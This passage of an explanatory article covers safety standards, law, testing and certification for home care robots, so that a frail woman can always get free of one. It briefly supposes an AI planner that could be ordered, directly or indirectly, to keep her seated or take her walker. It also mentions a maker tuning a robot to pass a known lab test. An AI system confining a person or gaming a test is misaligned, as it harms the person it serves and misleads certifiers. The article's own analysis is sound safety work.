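The same design could show whether films affect behavior if half of the volunteers first watched the curfew scene from "I, Robot" and the others watched something neutral. *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2020) describes a related experiment on how people evaluate a robot that they expect to become either a helpful assistant or a threatening competitor. Such experiments can separate cause from correlation, which the 2019 survey could not.

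Advertising should tell buyers how hard the robot is to move, in terms they can picture. For the home robot, that might be "You can push its arm away with about the force it takes to hold up three liters of water." The advertisement should add that small children may not be strong enough to do this. An unexplained percentage, like the 95% "backdrivability" listed for NEO, doesn't help a buyer. Horstmann and Krämer call for more realistic portrayals of social robots and quote another researcher's complaint that public presentations usually hide the unsolved problems. Their survey gives some support to the idea that media shape expectations, but it didn't test whether more accurate advertising would change what people do.

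The daughter needs accurate information at least as much as her mother does. If she has something like Asimov's First Law in mind, she will expect a robot that "keeps Mom safe" to keep her mother in the house, and she will think it has failed when it moves away from the door. Before she buys the robot, the manufacturer should tell her that it will warn her mother, offer to go with her and call for help, but won't hold her back. The manufacturer will probably lose some sales this way. But if the daughter finds out only on the evening her mother goes out in the dark, she may immediately ask for a setting that makes the robot block the doorway.

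## Meeting standards, law and certification

The daughter asks for a setting that makes the robot block the front door. Robot safety standards would not clearly forbid the manufacturer from adding it, because they mainly aim to prevent injury. A Massachusetts bill might forbid it if passed, because the bill would make it unlawful to use a robot to restrain someone.

According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin advised humanoid makers that standards are not law, but that a company has little choice about meeting them once customers or regulators demand certification.

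### Which standards cover a robot at home

Five international standards are relevant to the home robot, and only one of them is both finished and meant for a machine like it.

| Standard | What it covers | Status | Closest it comes to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Current, due for replacement | Clauses on stopping and force control |
| Revision of ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes and workplaces | Final draft in June 2026 | A clause on moving the robot in emergencies |
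| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Current | Limits on force and pressure when a robot clamps someone |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that have to keep balancing | Planned for about May 2028 | Still in development |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft in April 2026 | Still in development |

#### The 2014 standard for personal care robots

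ISO 13482:2014 covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carriers. A home robot is a mobile servant when it brings tea and a physical assistant when it helps someone out of an armchair. The standard excludes toys, medical devices, robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, and robots for military or "public force" use.

Several of its definitions affect people whom a robot is holding. ISO defines "allowed contact" as any touching that the manufacturer permits, whether or not the person touched agrees to it. A "user" is either the operator, who can change the robot's settings and start or stop it, or the person who benefits from its service. In this household, the daughter is the operator and her mother is the beneficiary. A manufacturer could therefore write in the manual that "the user can stop the robot at any time" when only the daughter can.

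A "safe state" is one in which the robot presents no impending hazard. A robot that has frozen with its arms on either side of a seated woman, without touching her, could arguably meet that definition. The standard also treats some steering as a normal function, since it gives a robot that corrects a person's chosen path to avoid collisions as an example of semi-autonomous operation.

Clause 4.2, on identifying hazards, gives a team the best basis for listing physical coercion as a hazard. It requires the manufacturer to consider wrong decisions by the robot and differences in users' knowledge, experience and physical condition, such as the woman's loss of strength in the evening. The clause also states that the standard's list of hazards is incomplete, so the team can add "cannot get out of the chair" without departing from the standard.

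Clause 4.3 requires the manufacturer to validate any numbers it uses to estimate risk, including numbers from other sources. For the 30 N limit, the team would have to show how it measured the woman's strength and why it set the limit at half that strength. The team would also have to justify copying a pain limit from a factory standard.

The standard's clause 5.12 covers incorrect autonomous decisions, clause 6.2 covers stopping and clause 6.7 covers force control. None of its clause headings mentions releasing a person. The standard defines a force limit as the most force a robot can exert on someone without creating an unacceptable risk. The 30 N limit fits that definition well if the team has already decided that trapping the woman is an unacceptable risk, but a much higher limit fits equally well if the team has considered only injuries.

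#### The revision

ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft that its members voted on from August to November 2024, widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in general. It adds requirements for cybersecurity and for robots that use elevators, and covers wearable robots in much more detail. It removes the clauses on person carriers and sets no requirements for transporting people. This is an unfortunate gap, because a robot that carries someone from bed to bathroom can confine or steer them more completely than one that brings them tea.

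The draft's most useful idea for preventing coercion is its class of "low-power wearable robot", defined as one "that a user can overpower." This definition compares the robot's strength with the user's, as an escape force does, rather than with a pain threshold. But a suit that a warehouse worker can overpower may be too strong for the woman, so manufacturers should state which users can overpower it. The class covers only wearable robots, although the same comparison would make sense for a robot arm in front of an armchair.

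A team can put its release requirements under other clauses in the draft. According to ISO's contents list, these include clauses on power failure or shutdown (4.2.4), physical contact during interaction (4.10.7), autonomous decisions (4.12) and moving the robot in emergencies (6.10). Clauses for wearable robots cover putting the robot on and taking it off (5.8) and assistance beyond a joint's range of motion (5.11). Annex C, which sets performance requirements for safety functions, is normative, so a manufacturer claiming to follow the standard also has to follow the annex.

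In June 2026, ISO listed the revision of ISO 13482 as a final draft in the approval phase. The testing company Intertek already calls it EN ISO 13482:2026 in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, which suggests that the company expected publication in 2026 but doesn't prove that the standard is out. A team starting now would do best to design for both editions.

#### Who writes the standards

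"Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships", a 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, criticizes the absence of older adults from standards committees. The standards give some support to this concern. In 2014, ISO wrote that a future edition might include more complete numbers for children, elderly people and pregnant women. Ten years later, ISO still warned in a footnote to the draft revision that the figures in two of the standards it relies on might not suit elderly people and children.

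Having older people on a committee might change which measurements it asks for, and whether it thinks "allowed contact" should depend on the manufacturer's permission alone. The missing measurements would still require laboratories and money. ISO takes comments through national standards bodies, so a manufacturer could pay a few older users to review a draft with an engineer and then submit their comments. This is a poor substitute for a vote, but it takes days instead of years.

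#### Borrowing from the factory

ISO 10218:2025 is for factories, but the team can still use it because it specifies how reliable each safety function has to be.

*The New Standards for Industrial Robots*, an article on the IBF Solutions website by a member of the standards committee, explains that the 2011 edition required performance level d for all safety functions. The new edition lists individual functions with a default level for each, such as c for an emergency stop and d for a protective stop. A designer can use the default or justify another level with a more thorough risk assessment.

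The new edition also creates a class of very weak robots that usually need only level b. A home robot shouldn't qualify on motor strength alone, because a weak robot can still block a doorway. The required "normal stop" is also designed around factory work, for occasions such as the end of a shift. It must happen safely, for example without unintentionally releasing the load. In a kitchen, the robot may be holding a person, who could then remain held after the stop.

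ZDNet Korea reports that in May 2025 ISO approved work on ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots, and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. However, the standard will cover industrial robots, and the committee is defining its scope to avoid overlap with ISO 13482. A maker of home humanoids such as NEO therefore can't assume that the new standard will solve the problem of letting go without falling.

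ISO 25874, still a working draft, could eventually close some of these gaps. ISO describes it as a standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots, and notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots. A requirement that every robot be able to release a person would fit in such a standard.

### What European law adds

The Machinery Directive sets the essential health and safety requirements for machines sold in the European Union until January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces it. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has listed as harmonised, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that the EU listed ISO 10218:2025 under the directive on September 7, 2026, only a few months before the changeover. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex for each law, so its committee evidently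 meant it to work under both.

Three of the essential requirements bear directly on a hold:

- A machine must have a means of preventing a person from being enclosed in it or, if that is impossible, a means of calling for help. A court might or might not decide that a robot "encloses" someone between its arms and an armchair. Even if it does, calling for help could be enough in some cases.
- An emergency stop must not create additional risks and must, where necessary, trigger protective movements. Opening the hand and moving the arms aside after a stop would fit this well.
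- If the power fails, nothing that the machine is holding may fall. This conflicts with a gripper that opens in a power cut to free a trapped wrist.

The team could reduce the conflict over the gripper by shaping its lower finger like a hook. When the fingers open, a pan would stay hanging by its handle, but the woman could lift her wrist out. This wouldn't work for a jar, so the robot would have to carry jars on a tray.

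Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines containing them. The home robot's release controller follows fixed rules, but its speech detector may be a trained model. It is debatable whether a model counts as self-evolving if the manufacturer trained it once and it does not learn in the home. The team can make this question matter less by ensuring that the push, the time limit and the free-swinging joints release the woman even if the speech detector detects nothing.

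The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treated AI safety components as high-risk when product law required a third party to assess the product. A manufacturer has to check whether this rule is still in the current texts before it plans its assessment.

### A bill against robots that restrain people

Massachusetts bill H.5444 would make it unlawful to use a robot to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain someone, or to attempt such restraint. It would also prohibit armed robots. The state's House of Representatives passed the bill 155–1 on May 20, 2026, according to House Speaker Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026).

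After the House passed the bill, it went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, according to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, an article by the law firm Mintz. Formal sessions were due to end on July 31. Mintz thought the Senate could pass the bill separately or add it to a larger package, such as an economic development bill. Manufacturers should check whether it has since become law.

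An earlier version, H.1978, shows how such a law could be enforced. Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), as the bill is titled, has a ban on restraint that closely matches the House's summary of H.5444, though other details may differ. A first offense would carry up to two and a half years in a house of correction, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. A repeat offense would carry a maximum of ten years in state prison and a $15,000 fine. Individuals could also sue for damages or a court order, and would recover their legal fees if they won.

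#### Testing the wording on a care robot

H.1978 defines a robotic device as one that can move and that operates "at a distance from its operator or supervisor," following commands, sensor data or both. The home robot meets this definition when the daughter is at work. If she orders it to keep her mother in and it holds the front door shut, she has a serious problem under the bill.

The bill covers restraint much less well when nobody ordered it. It applies to a person who uses a robot *to* restrain someone, which suggests that the person must intend the restraint. A jammed gripper probably falls outside it, and so does a robot that stops in a doorway without detecting the woman. If the daughter says only "prevent falls" and the robot's planner keeps her mother seated, it is hard to say who used the robot to restrain anyone. The criminal penalty also requires that the person acted knowingly.

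H.1978 may also cover too much. It doesn't define "physically restrain" or mention consent. If a nurse asks the robot to hold the woman's arm still for a blood test and the woman agrees, the nurse might have to rely on a court to read consent into the word "restrain". The same applies to a robot that briefly blocks the cellar stairs. The bill exempts defense work and allows waivers for education, entertainment and research into preventing weaponization, but it has no exemption or waiver for care. By contrast, English law permits carers to restrain people if the restraint is necessary and proportionate.

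A clearer clause might prohibit using a robot to restrict someone's movement against their wishes, or knowingly selling a function for that purpose. It could exempt brief action against an immediate danger that the person hasn't noticed. This would directly cover the door-blocking setting without affecting the blood test.

#### A suit and a police robot

Someone wearing a powered suit is usually its operator and is not at a distance from it, so the suit may not count as a robotic device. If an employer or therapist controls the suit remotely, it may count, because the operator is then at a distance. An unwilling wearer's protection would depend on where the controls are. A motorized walker raises the same difficulty, because its user has her hands on it while her daughter's settings may determine where it goes.

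The police exemption in H.1978 lets officers use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. It doesn't mention restraint, and the ban applies "whether or not acting under color of law." Read literally, the bill would let police use a robot to blow open a door in an emergency, but not to pin an armed man behind it. H.5444 also has exemptions for law enforcement, and a department would need to check whether they are broader.

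H.1978 requires the police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property wherever an officer would need one. They must also record each use and its purpose, and the state must publish the information every year.

#### For and against

Mintz argues that the bill fills a gap in the law by targeting specific dangerous uses without restricting robotics in general. Manufacturers have their own reason to want a ban, because armed robots could damage public trust in the technology. Boston Dynamics, the industry group MassRobotics and a trade association for uncrewed vehicles testified in support of the Senate version in July 2025. Representative Michael Day, who co-chairs the judiciary committee, describes the House bill as a way to protect civil rights.

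The best-documented criticism comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in September 2024 after both chambers had passed it unanimously. According to Mintz, his reason was that the bill would have limited beneficial police uses of robots. That is a real drawback if a robot can hold an armed person without putting an officer in danger. But Newsom's reason doesn't bear on whether a family should be able to use a robot to keep a relative indoors, which a legislature could decide separately.

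A legislature can ban robots that restrain people without scaring companies away from robots that help people stand, if it defines "restrain". The care industry might object to a broad ban that leaves the word undefined, because the threat of prison could well make a manufacturer avoid any gripping at all.

### From a hazard to a safety function

A manufacturer that wants certification starts with the risk assessment. ISO provides worked examples for mobile servant robots with high and low risk, which a team can use as a model. Each hazard then needs an entry that a reviewer can follow from beginning to end. For the arm in front of the armchair, it might read:

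| Part of the entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The arm stops in front of her and she can't get up |
| Person at risk | The woman, who can push with 40 N on a tired evening |
| Design measure | Shoulder and elbow hinges that swing freely without power |
| Safety function | A push of 10 N starts a release that takes no more than two seconds if she is seated |
| Required performance level | d |
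| Checks | Practical tests, force measurements, examination of circuits and software |
| Information for use | PUSH signs and a monthly exercise |

The level comes from the separate scale for restriction described earlier. The team then has to show that the function reaches level d, which allows at most about one dangerous failure in a million hours. It does this mainly by analysis. Suppose the robot has two independent ways to release a person, each of which fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and that it tests both every day. Both would fail by coincidence on the same day about once in 400 million hours.

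Failures with a common cause matter much more than independent ones. If one failure in fifty disables both releases at once, for example because spilled soup reaches both circuits, both are lost about once in five million hours, which is still within level d. If one failure in five disables both, they are lost about once in 500,000 hours, and the function misses the level. A second release therefore helps much less if it shares a sensor, battery or computer with the first.

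A performance level under ISO 13849 depends on how the system is built, whether it detects its own faults, and how the developers avoided software errors, as well as on its failure rate.

### What tests can prove

ISO's *Robotics* (2020), the report on test methods for ISO 13482, lets the manufacturer choose the tests and their settings based on its risk assessment. The report's force control test covers both intended and unintended contact, so it is well suited to measuring the 30 N limit. The chapter on autonomous decisions lists only one method, for identifying objects. That method wouldn't reveal a planner that takes the woman's walker away, so the team has to write its own tests for the planner.

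Some of the standard test conditions would also make a release look easier or harder than it is at home:

- The robot starts with a full battery. The team should repeat the release tests when the battery is nearly empty.
- The floor has a friction coefficient between 0.75 and 1.0 unless the manufacturer specifies otherwise. On such a floor, the 60 kg robot with locked wheels resists sliding with about 440 to 590 N, compared with 353 N at 0.6. The team should also test on the floors people have.
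- Dummies replace people where possible. This is right for falls, but a dummy can't change its mind halfway out of a chair.

A separate ISO document describes how to measure force and pressure when robots touch people. It covers professional uses, not consumer robots, though others may use its methods. According to the 2020 report, nobody had yet evaluated ISO 13482's own tests broadly, and too few laboratories could carry them out for a formal comparison of results. A pass is therefore better evidence when another laboratory has repeated it.

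#### Three thousand releases

Suppose the team tests the release 3,000 times and it never fails. If the true chance of failure per attempt is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

If the release works in all 3,000 test attempts, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 0.1% of attempts. This limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. At 30 seconds per attempt, the test takes 25 hours, which a manufacturer can easily manage. If one attempt fails, the team needs about 4,740 attempts in total to support the same limit.

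For a woman who needs ten releases a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean one failure every 100 days. Per hour, that is about 400 times the rate level d allows and 40 times the rate for level b. To show by testing alone that the system meets level d's rate, the team would need about 1.25 million releases without a failure. This would take one robot about 14 months of working day and night, and the tests still wouldn't show that the system's design meets the other conditions for level d.

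The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the team spreads 3,000 attempts over the 160 combinations of place, trigger and robot state proposed earlier, each combination gets about 19. Even if all 19 succeed, the team can conclude only that the release fails less than about 15% of the time in that combination. The tests might therefore miss a robot that often fails to respond to "let go" while it is restarting its software.

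The same problem arises with people. Thirty volunteers who each escape 100 times also produce 3,000 successes, but the robot may fail repeatedly with a certain kind of person, such as someone with a very quiet voice. With only 30 people tested, as many as one user in ten could be someone the robot never releases. The team should test more people with fewer attempts each.

### Using a safety case to argue the rest

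No single test can show that the robot leaves the woman in charge of her movements. A safety case combines several kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It supports each claim with narrower claims and ultimately with evidence, and it lists its assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them.

In 2023, Porter, Habli and colleagues proposed PRAISE, a template that extends this method from safety to ethics. It draws on justice, beneficence, non-maleficence and respect for human autonomy, with transparency in a supporting role, and they apply it to an imaginary robotaxi service. For the home robot, the main claim of the autonomy argument could be that "the robot does not restrict her movement against her wishes, except in the cases on this list." The supporting claims below show one possible way to apply the template to this household.

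| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows how the robot could restrict her | The list of people, forms and causes; records from supervised trials | An incident of a kind that isn't on the list |
| Every restriction ends when she objects or the time limit expires | Force measurements, release tests and trials with weak volunteers | A bad evening when she can't push and the timer fails |
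| Nobody can use the robot to keep her in without a decision for that occasion | Attempts to get the planner to do so by direct and indirect orders | "Don't help her up after nine" |
| She has a real say in how the robot behaves | Her own choices, made with someone other than her daughter present | Her daughter answered for her |
| She knows that she can stop it | The monthly pushing exercise | She passes one day and has forgotten by the next |

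The 3,000 releases support only part of the second claim. Suppose the release and the timer each fail in 0.1% of attempts. If the failures are independent, she stays trapped once in a million attempts. But if the two share a computer and one release failure in twenty also stops the timer, she stays trapped once in 20,000 attempts, or 50 times as often. A reviewer who reads the argument will want to know whether they share a computer, which the reviewer couldn't learn from the test results alone.

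A cautious robot may also conflict with PRAISE's principle of justice, because the daughter may get most of the benefit, by worrying less at work, while her mother bears the restrictions. A case that only adds up benefits and burdens for the household would hide this, so the team should list them for each person. It should also be reluctant to count the daughter's relief as a reason for limiting her mother.

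A manufacturer that wants to sell a robot can always find evidence in the robot's favor, and a long safety case may persuade people by its length alone. The right-hand column of the table is partly meant to guard against this. The manufacturer could also pay someone outside the design team to try to refute each claim and publish what they find.

### Outside review

The outside reviewer should see the safety case, the hazard entries and the raw test records, and should choose some release tests without warning the manufacturer. If the manufacturer knows every test in advance, it may tune the robot to recognize the exact push the laboratory uses. In an unannounced test, the reviewer might ask a volunteer to twist free, whisper or go limp.

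JSA, the Japanese standards body, already has rules for certifying personal care robots under JIS B 8445, Japan's counterpart to ISO 13482. The rules distinguish regular or continuous production from limited production to order. The distinction matters for release because a reviewer normally tests samples. If a clutch slips at 15 Nm on the sample but at 20 Nm on a later robot, the force needed at half a meter rises from 30 N to 40 N, the most the woman can manage in the evening. A manufacturer of 10,000 robots should therefore measure the slipping torque of every clutch before the robot leaves the factory.

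In North America, a certifier may also use UL 3300, which Intertek discusses together with ISO 13482. A buyer should ask what any certificate covers. An ISO 13482 certificate is good evidence that someone considered collisions, batteries and falls, but the standard doesn't clearly require that a frail person be able to get free. The manufacturer could attach a short statement giving the robot's greatest resistance, its longest hold and the strength of the weakest volunteer who escaped.

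### After a software update

The certified robot may change within weeks, because its manufacturer can replace its planner overnight. Repeating the whole assessment after every change would be slow enough to discourage useful repairs, but without reassessment the certificate would no longer describe the robot in use. The team can avoid both problems by deciding in advance how much reassessment each kind of change requires.

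| What changes | What the team repeats |
|---|---|
| The planner's AI model | Tests of direct and indirect orders to restrain her; 300 releases with the new planner running |
| The speech detector | Tests with old, quiet and slurred voices and with the television on |
| The release controller or its thresholds | All 3,000 releases, the trials with volunteers and the outside review |
| The gripper's fingers | Squeeze force, friction and the pull needed to escape |

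The smaller test for the planner is a reasonable compromise. If the update causes one release in a hundred to fail, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of revealing the problem. But the smaller test is justified only if the planner can't affect the release controller, so the reviewer should check that separation first. If the two share memory or a processor, a change to the planner requires the full test.

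Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan can count as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and if it requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on a manufacturer's duties. This could apply to a company that sells an add-on that makes someone else's robot stop a parent from leaving home. The original manufacturer can make such add-ons harder to build by preventing outside software from keeping the robot in a doorway.

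After an update, each robot should also test itself before it touches anyone. It could close its hand around a padded bar on its charging dock, wait for a spring to pull with 10 N, and confirm that the hand lets go. If it fails, it should keep its arms folded and tell the household why the woman will need someone else's help that morning.
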